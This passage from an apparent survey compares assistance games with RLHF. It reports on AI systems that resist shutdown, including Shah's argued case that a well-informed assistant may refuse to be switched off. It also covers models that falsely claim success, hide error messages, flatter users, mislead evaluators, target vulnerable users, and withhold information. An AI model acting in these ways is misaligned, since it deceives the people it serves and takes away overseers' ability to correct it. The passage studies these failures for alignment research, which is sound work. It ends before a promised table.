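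The loss from separating learning and acting also depends on how much the robot already knows. If Alice wants apple with probability p, and apple is the likeliest filling, guessing apple is worth 2 + 8p points and a full answer adds 8(1 − p). The robot should ask if p is below 87.5%. The two-phase learner, which has to delay the whole pie to get an answer, should wait only if p is below 50%. Separation loses 3 points when p is 50% or less, 1.4 points at 70%, and nothing from 87.5% upwards, where the best plan is to bake an apple pie without asking.

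### Questions that can wait

Both kinds of system can choose which questions to ask. Shah imagined a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function before it starts work. It reasonably asks what time he likes to have dinner, but later it asks what colour he would paint his house and where he would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers would be informative about θ. A person wouldn't ask the last two questions because the situations probably won't come up, but a system needs its planning component to work that out.

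A learner that ranks questions by how much uncertainty they remove can get the order badly wrong. The filling has three equally likely answers, so asking about it provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. If the owner is equally likely to choose any of 16 colours for the house, asking about the paint provides 4 bits. The learner would ask about the paint first, even if nobody planned to paint the house.

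Designers could fix this by weighting each question by the chance that the answer will matter, but a two-phase learner would still have to ask too early. Suppose there are 20 possible jobs, each with a 5% chance of coming up and an answer worth 5.33 if it does. In advance, each answer is worth only 0.05 × 5.33 = 0.27, less than the 1 lost by asking, so the learner is right not to ask. It then has to guess whenever one of the jobs comes up. An assistant that can wait until a job comes up asks one question on average, for an average net gain of 4.33.

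*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when people are least sure what information would help the machine. By contrast, when one person explains a task to another, they usually keep communicating throughout, and the teacher responds to what the learner does.

### Helping before anyone asks

An assistant can also learn without asking questions. In Shah's kitchen example, the robot begins with an obviously useful job, putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. While it does this, it notices the human starting to collect ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

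A reward learner could do something similar, but only on the next task, because inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstration and the robot's own work as separate episodes. The robot would watch the person bake a whole cake and help with a later one. An assistant with a joint policy uses what it learns in the first half of a task to help with the second half. In the writing example, it could see the user change "color" to "colour" in her introduction and then use British spelling in the captions it was already correcting.

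Shah added the condition that the robot has to know enough about the world and about what people are likely to want. In an example from his earlier work on inferring preferences from the state of a room, an unbroken vase on a table suggests that somebody wants it intact, but only to a robot that knows a broken vase is very hard to put back together. If the robot also assumes that people are noisily rational, it might look at the world's food supply and infer that Western countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere. Shah thought we would perhaps not want it to learn this, though he considered it an accurate reading of what those countries do.

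People's behavior can be especially misleading while they are still learning what they like. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helped people who were learning which of several options gave the highest reward. The robot improved most of their results when it modeled them as learning. When it assumed that they already knew the best option and made occasional mistakes, they sometimes did worse than with no help.

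Theorists have recently made some progress on learning from actions alone. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated interactions in which the human can see a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the pair earned and what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. Their algorithms are the first for this repeated game proven to be efficient.

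### The off switch

The value of information also explains when a machine has a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that is considering some action and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U to her.
- It can announce its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
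- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot wants to maximize the human's reward. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose the action's value, U, is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive. This happens two-thirds of the time, and U then averages 1, so waiting is worth 2/3 × 1, or about 0.667. The extra 0.167 is the average harm she prevents by blocking the action in the other third of cases, where U averages −0.5.

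In general, the robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of two quantities:

min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

If the robot lets the human decide whether it should act, it can expect to do at least as well as it would by switching itself off or acting at once. It can expect to do better than either if it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The robot effectively learns from her decision whether the action is a good idea, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result as exactly analogous to the theorem that the value of information is never negative.

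The game assumes that waiting doesn't reduce utility. If waiting reduced it by more than 0.167 in this example, the robot should act without waiting, by the same rule that determines when it should ask about the filling. The incentive to wait also gets weaker, and can disappear, if the human makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot should do for any belief about U and any pattern of human error.

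### Why certainty removes the incentive

Now suppose the robot is certain that U is 0.5, so acting is worth 0.5. If the human never makes a mistake, she will let it act, so waiting is worth 0.5 too. If there is a 10% chance that she switches it off by mistake, waiting is worth only 0.45. A robot that is certain of the reward gains nothing by deferring to her, and it loses something whenever she might be wrong.

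A two-phase learner has the same problem even if it is still uncertain when its learning phase ends. It plans with the average reward, so it values the action at 0.5 whatever the human does. It may know that people switch robots off a third of the time, but it treats this as a random failure. Waiting therefore seems to be worth 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.33, so the learner prefers to disable the switch and act, although waiting is really worth 0.667.

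A robot that is uncertain about the reward can act on the average of the possible rewards without loss if it will get no further evidence about which one is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch violates this condition, because a person who presses it gives the robot evidence about the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a robot that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but extra uncertainty made the robot worse at choosing a good action to propose, even though it was more likely to wait. This problem was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so designers shouldn't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible.

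### What retraining and conversation recover

Developers can recover some of these losses by retraining on new feedback. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that only academics collect their training data, stop, and run a final test. Real systems keep adapting to new data, and he sees the inclusion of this adaptation in the mathematics of assistance games as an advantage. In his thesis, he also identifies changing a system's incentives over time as a theoretical solution to the harm caused by optimizing a fixed, incomplete objective.

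Repeated rounds of RLHF give the assistant a better first guess. If feedback shows that 60% of customers want apple, guessing apple is worth 6.8 instead of 4.67. This is still less than 9, because the percentage doesn't show what Alice wants tonight. If she complains about a cherry pie, her feedback helps the next customer.

Conversation can recover much more, because a language model can base its next reply on what the user types. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes getting information about preferences from the human at runtime as one of the key features of its approach, in contrast to giving the machine a fixed, known objective (CHAI, 2020). A chatbot trained with RLHF can also receive information at runtime, so it could in principle make the crust first, leave questions until they are relevant and learn from the user's edits.

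As with clarifying questions, whether it learns to do these things depends on raters thinking ahead. They would have to recognize that an unfilled crust is useful at four o'clock, even though no one has chosen a filling yet. This is much harder when the assistant should leave several decisions open during a day's work, because a rater would have to judge each unfinished stage by everything it makes possible later.

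Neither retraining nor conversation makes the policy treat the reward as uncertain. What the user types becomes part of the prompt, but it can't change how the reward model scores responses. If the raters consistently preferred confident answers to accurate ones, then when a user objects to a confident mistake, the reward model may give its highest score to a confident defence of the mistake, and training would reward that defence.

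Developers can train a model to accept correction by having raters reward it for doing so. This may work well in practice, but the model then defers because deference was rewarded in training, and it may not defer in situations unlike those the raters saw. Training also gives the current policy no reward for keeping later corrections possible, whereas the robot in the off-switch game has a higher expected reward if it leaves its off switch enabled.

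## Failures of RLHF, and whether assistance games would have avoided them

Assistants trained with RLHF sometimes flatter users, report success when a task has failed, or write responses that score well without helping anyone. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the user's true goal rather than the user's feedback. Their Minecraft experiments did not test this claim, since they had no RLHF-trained assistant for comparison. Two experiments from other researchers' studies of these failures come close to a direct test, because they replaced a human-like grader with an answer key.

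The claim combines two changes to training. One is to grade the assistant against the person's real goal. The other is to train a single policy that plans a whole interaction while it is uncertain about that goal. Suppose the user asks the writing assistant to check the totals in her report, and it can't open her spreadsheet. It has three possible replies, with invented values:

| Reply | Her approval at the end | Real value of this reply alone | Real value of the whole conversation |
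| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim that the totals are right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Admit that the check failed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask her to paste the figures, then check them | 9 | −1 | 9 |

In this example, a policy that maximizes approval makes the false claim even if it plans the whole conversation, because the claim still earns 10 points of approval and the best alternative earns 9. A policy graded on the real value of each reply admits the failure instead. Only a policy that is graded on real value and also plans the whole conversation asks the question, which makes it 6 points more useful than the one that just admits the failure.

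Even with perfect grading, a policy can have one reason to lie. If the user gives up whenever she hears bad news, a policy graded on whether she finishes the report may do better by hiding it. A designer can prevent this by rewarding honesty, but then the honesty comes from the reward function, not from the structure of the game.

### Overoptimizing the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues had already found that pushing a reward model's scores too high made summaries worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changed as optimization increased, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices. They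 then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well. The first is for best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one, and the second is for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

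Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula peaks at d = 2.5, where the gold reward is 1.25. That peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 drafts. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers the gold reward to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using runs with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the result of a run with 60,000.

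Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty, which RLHF developers use partly to prevent overoptimization of the reward model, worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Some of the gap between the two scores is luck. If the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then each extra point on the small model's score brings half a point of gold score on average. But noise of this kind would never make the gold score fall, so the small models must also have made more damaging errors.

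More feedback helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K is large enough for log M to be the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 improves performance by about 12%.

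Merging the reward model and the policy into one network doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that do this by training a policy directly on comparisons. The overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The underlying problem seems to be that a finite set of comparisons is an imperfect guide to what people want, and a policy can exploit its gaps with or without a separate reward model.

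An assistance game with an exact reward would avoid this kind of overoptimization. In the Minecraft game, the reward is progress toward a hidden blueprint, so there is no learned estimate to exploit. Any other method with an exact reward would avoid the problem too. If Gao and colleagues had trained their policy on the gold score itself, there would have been no gap between the training reward and the gold score.

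Accounting for uncertainty about the reward reduces overoptimization, as long as the assistant assigns high uncertainty to its poor estimates. Suppose the gold scores of possible drafts, which represent their true quality, have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A familiar-looking draft gets a measured score of 2, with a noise variance of 0.25, and a very strange one gets 4, with a noise variance of 4. An assistant that accounts for the noise discounts the noisier score more, so its expected gold scores are 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 for the familiar draft and 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 for the strange one, and it picks the familiar draft. RLHF developers can do something similar by giving less weight to scores on which several reward models disagree.

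### Sycophancy

A sycophantic assistant seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all five. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

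"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful responses.

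Sharma and colleagues wrote and collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, compared responses that corrected the user to persuasive false responses that agreed with the user. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the persuasive false response above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

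The last part of the study isolates the effect of the grader. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception, and a grader picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses picked by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic. An ideal grader that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25%. The same model wrote the responses in both cases, and it neither tracked uncertainty about the user's goal nor planned a conversation. Changing the grader alone therefore removed about two-thirds of the sycophancy. The rest presumably came from cases where the model had written no truthful response.

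In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it was so sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard evaluations and small user trials. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. This is OpenAI's own explanation, not a controlled experiment, but it fits the evidence that users reward agreement.

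More recent evidence suggests that the pressure from human feedback is weaker and less uniform than this episode might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Raters chose the more validating response somewhat more often on average, but many pairs were tied, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets. These figures describe the training data, and even a small bias there could have a large effect on a policy that optimizes hard against it.

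Assistance-game training would reduce sycophancy and could remove the reward for it on factual questions. It wouldn't remove every cause. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and an assistance-game designer would probably start from a similar pretrained model.

Many requests also have no factually correct answer. If a user asks for comments on her poem, the designer has to decide whether she wants encouragement or criticism, and a mistake would train the assistant to give the wrong one. Assistance games move this part of the problem into the human model. Joint planning does help, since the assistant can ask which she wants and treat "I wrote this" as information about her feelings without concluding that she wants praise.

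### Misleading the evaluator

Raters can also be wrong because they don't see everything the assistant did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this case. A human sees only the observations o that a sequence of events s produces, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what really happened. If she compares results by how good she expects them to be, RLHF learns the return

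G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

where G is the true return and the sum runs over all the sequences s′ that she considers possible. The policy then maximizes how good its work looks to her.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time and that success is worth 10. A failure is worth −2, or −3 if the agent hid the errors, because hidden errors make the failure harder to repair. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a probability p that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried to install the software, which is worth 0.

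| Plan | True value | How it looks to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install and show any errors | 4 | 4 |
| Install and hide any errors | 3.5 | 5 − 1.5p |
| Do nothing | 0 | −3p |

Hiding the errors looks best whenever p is below 2/3, so RLHF would teach the agent to show them only if the user were quite suspicious of empty logs.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, when the policy makes the human evaluator overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and looks better as a result. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to stop her underestimating its work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that if no truly optimal policy is best according to RLHF, the policy that is best according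 to RLHF must do at least one of these things. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes evaluators worse at judging a model's output. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

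For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded each program for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

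| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

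The outputs became barely more correct. The question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers stopped contradicting themselves. The programming model produced tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests, which were not used in training. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

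Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with the correct answers, or the full set of tests, as the reward. The models then produced correct outputs more often, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. This is the best available evidence on the claim by Laidlaw and colleagues, and it supports half of that claim, because grading against the true goal greatly reduced the misleading behaviour. But the benefit came entirely from the grading, since the training algorithm was still PPO, the model still produced one output at a time, and the goal was never uncertain.

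In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly.

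Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

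This model had learned to infer something hidden about each user and act on it, as an assistance-game policy does. Because the model was rewarded for approval, this ability made it more dangerous. Planning further ahead might make this worse, but when Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, the training was too unstable to tell. Training an interactive policy on a simulated user's satisfaction would therefore leave the incentive to mislead unchanged, and could give the assistant better ways to mislead.

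A more accurate model of the human only partly solves the problem. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF with an exact model of how the human forms beliefs from what she sees. In four versions of two small installation problems, ordinary RLHF always chose the wrong plan. The modified method chose the right plan in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her choices reveal only an average of how she values the two cases, and some reward functions that fit every choice still favour hiding errors. An assistance game that had to infer her goal from the same choices would have the same problem. Grading the agent on the actual state of the computer would remove the problem.

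### Merging people's preferences

RLHF normally fits one reward function to the choices of many raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when those choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and whether she was told to look for helpful responses or harmless ones.

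They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users are well off. Information about the grants is worth 0 to them and 10 to the rest, and essay tips are worth 1 to everyone. The grant information is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the tips. But users prefer the tips in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the tips higher.

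With more than two options, the reward model can end up following a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if developers compare randomly chosen pairs of responses and fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model ranks each response by its average probability of beating the others. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so its average is 60%. B beats C every time and A 40% of the time, for an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first.

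Raters can also exploit the rule. If the larger group falsely reports that it prefers C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed keeping RLHF but estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range shows that raters disagreed or applied different standards. They found that penalizing responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer the output of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Many jailbreaks work by creating a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the range is widest when the two conflict.

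Joint planning matters more here than for the other failures. An assistance game gives each simulated student her own goal. If the chatbot can ask about family income and asking lowers the score by 0.5, it can give grant information to the 20% of students who need it and essay tips to the rest, for an average score of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.3. True-goal grading without the question would lead the chatbot to give everyone the grant information, for an average of 2. Ordinary RLHF would average 1.

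These figures depend on the designers simulating the right mix of students. If only 5% of the simulated students came from low-income families, asking would appear to be worth 0.95, less than the 1 from essay tips, and the policy would learn to give everyone the tips. Assistance-game training therefore reduces the harm from merging preferences when people want different things for themselves, but it can still fail if the human model has the wrong mix of people. When one user's request would harm somebody else, somebody still has to decide whose interests count and by how much, because the two-player game doesn't specify this.

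### Who supplies the answer key

In a simulation, the designer chooses the user's goal before the conversation starts, so the assistant can be scored on whether it achieved that goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing this for language models by collecting task descriptions and having one model play a user who wants a task done. The assistant would see only the conversation. Another model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score. For programming, the score could come from a set of tests that the simulated user can't see.

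A developer using RLHF could also give the judge the hidden goal, score single replies and train the policy with PPO as before, much as Wen and colleagues did with correct answers in their experiment. A laboratory mainly concerned about deception could therefore get much of the benefit without solving an assistance game. But the policy would still lack the questions and hedged actions that come from planning under uncertainty.

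Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that their proposal for language models would give the assistant "less incentive" to deceive, which is more cautious than their general claim. The caution is justified because a model that judges the result can also make mistakes. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from their training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, and GPT-4o-mini often missed this. A judge with the user's real goal and a record of the failed booking would be more likely to notice this, though it could still miss problems that neither the goal nor the record covers.

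Developers can't directly observe what real users want. The user in the writing example knows whether she wants a copy-edit, but the developer sees only what she types, what she clicks and perhaps what happens to the report later. A system that learns from real conversations therefore has to go back to relying on feedback.

In an assistance game, the assistant can at least treat that feedback as evidence about her goal rather than as the reward itself. Suppose an installation has a 50% chance of having worked, and the user gives a thumbs-up 90% of the time when she believes it worked and 10% of the time when she believes it failed. If she has seen an accurate log, a thumbs-up raises the probability of success to 90%. If the assistant told her it worked regardless of the result, she is equally likely to approve either way, and the probability stays at 50%. An assistant that understood this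 would gain nothing from a thumbs-up it got by lying, and would learn more by showing her the log. But if it modeled her as always knowing the result, the same thumbs-up would raise its estimate of success to 90%, so lying would make its work look better by its own estimate.

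## How assistance games fail when the model of the human is wrong

If the designers of an assistance game give the assistant the wrong list of possible goals, the wrong probabilities or the wrong human model, it can misunderstand even an order to stop. Even when the designers get everything right, the optimal behaviour can include things users might dislike, such as hiding information from them.

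### Orders that look like mistakes

In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to accept shutdown because the human's decision gives it information about its plan. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove that reason. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows its value. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

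| θ | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, according to the faulty robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action for both values of θ. It also assumes that the human gives the best order at least 99% of the time, so it treats any other order, including an order to shut down, as a rare mistake. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 then lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human orders.

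Carey tried several repairs. If the programmers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But a faulty robot that can avoid the places where she could stop it will do so. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what it would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding the button lowers the robot's reward, and fails if the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding it. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. He thought this was feasible within CIRL.

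A wrong prior can cause the same problem, though in a case like this it has to be very wrong. Suppose a plan is worth 2 if it is harmless and −50 if it is harmful, and the human gives the right order 99% of the time. After an order to stop, the robot should comply if the probability of harm is now above 1/26, which it will be if it was above about 1 in 2,500 before the order. A robot that underestimates the danger would therefore usually still stop. If its designers left the danger out of the prior altogether, it would never stop, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

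### When the assistant has learned enough

The same calculation applies to a robot that has become confident by learning. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, a critique from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty is only a temporary reason to defer. A robot may let people stop it because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it would do better to learn what they know by observing them, and afterwards it has no reason to defer.

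This is most worrying if the machine's list of possible goals never included the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to tile the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Even if it learned the colour, it could still make the paperclips.

Shah doesn't object to a well-informed assistant that refuses to be switched off. He points out that good parents don't grant the wish of a toddler in a rage who wants them dead. He also expects an assistant with the right model to be slow to decide that it has learned enough. If it had a billion years to act, spending a thousand years to learn a single fact would use only a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it did afterwards.

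He worries that the margin for error may be narrow. Suppose the robot in the last example has learned enough to put the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000. If she orders it to stop, the probability rises to only about 1%, and carrying on is worth 1.5 on average. If its model is right, it should ignore her. But if the probability should have been 1 in 100, her order raises it to about 50%, and carrying on loses 24 on average.

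Shah is unsure that small errors in the model of the human would lead to disaster, because people provide a great deal of evidence about what they want, including that they don't want to be murdered. A critic replied that a machine that learns only from people's goal-directed actions could still go badly wrong, because the noisily rational formula lets it infer little about how someone ranks distant futures that she can do almost nothing to bring about. Shah agreed about the formula, but expects any realistic assistant to learn from what people say as well. No experiment has settled how wrong the model can be before the result is disastrous.

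### When the assistant knows more than the user

Even a perfectly rational user can't always make the best decision, because she may not see what the assistant sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values.

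| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, her best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because the assistant gains the 3 points that she would have blocked.

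If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the matching code, for an average of 2, and it could always defer to her. Garber and colleagues proved that full communication from the assistant always makes this possible. Partial improvements can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, letting the user see the full version number instead of its first digit raises the best average from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then stops asking about one of the two types of code. The game has only one decision and no penalty for asking, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

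An assistant can also affect what the user sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define interference as choosing an action that gives the user less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the reward. They proved that if the assistant knows nothing the user doesn't, some optimal pair of policies avoids interference. In one example, an installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards gives a reward of 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user should not run the experiment. A log lets her run it only when the installation succeeded, for an average reward of 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on. RLHF can teach an agent to hide the kind of error message such a log would show.

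Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons why an assistant that shares the user's goal might still interfere:

- **It knows something that it can't tell her.** A user wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. It hides the incompatible ones from the list. If she knows that this is its policy, the shorter list tells her more than the full one would.
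- **It wants to learn her preferences.** A user has to choose between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant makes one of them look like a machine with graphics processors, to find out which kind she prefers before it makes a more important choice for her. Her first choice is worth at most 1 point and the later one is worth 10.
- **She makes mistakes.** A user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The assistant shows her the summary.

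If the assistant and the user can send each other messages freely, the first two reasons no longer apply. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter.

The third reason depends entirely on the model of the human. A noisily rational user with β = 1 chooses the worse setting 27% of the time when the gap is 1, but only 2% of the time when she expects a gap of 4. The summary always leaves her expecting a gap of 4, so she averages 3.93 with it, compared with 3.86 with the manual. But if her real β is 0.3, she averages 3.41 with the manual and 3.07 with the summary. An assistant that wrongly assumed β = 1 would hide the manual expecting her to gain 0.07, and she would lose 0.33 instead. It is also unclear whether real people become this much more careless when they learn that less is at stake, since Emmons and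 colleagues ran no tests on people.

In one simulation, a user chose among five products and the assistant could hide some of them. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four, which amounts to choosing for her. When the assistant had no private information about the products, hiding any of them made the average outcome worse.

### Users who are learning or teaching

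In all these models, the user is assumed to know what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, which came out of the project that Hadfield-Menell and his intern, Lawrence Chan, began in 2017, drops this assumption. In each round, the user requests one of several options. The robot then picks an option, which may not be the one she requested, and only she sees how good it was.

The main theorem concerns a robot that picks whatever a person has requested most often. This works if she knows the best option and sometimes makes a mistake. If she is still learning and always requests what has worked best so far, the pair can get stuck on a worse option forever. Suppose she has a report template that works half the time and tries a new one that would work 80% of the time. If the new template fails on the first attempt, which has a 20% chance of happening, she goes back to the old one, and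 the robot takes her repeated requests as evidence that she prefers it. A robot that modeled her as still learning would occasionally try the new template again.

The experiment used four options and 50 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 in each round. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward of five simulated users.

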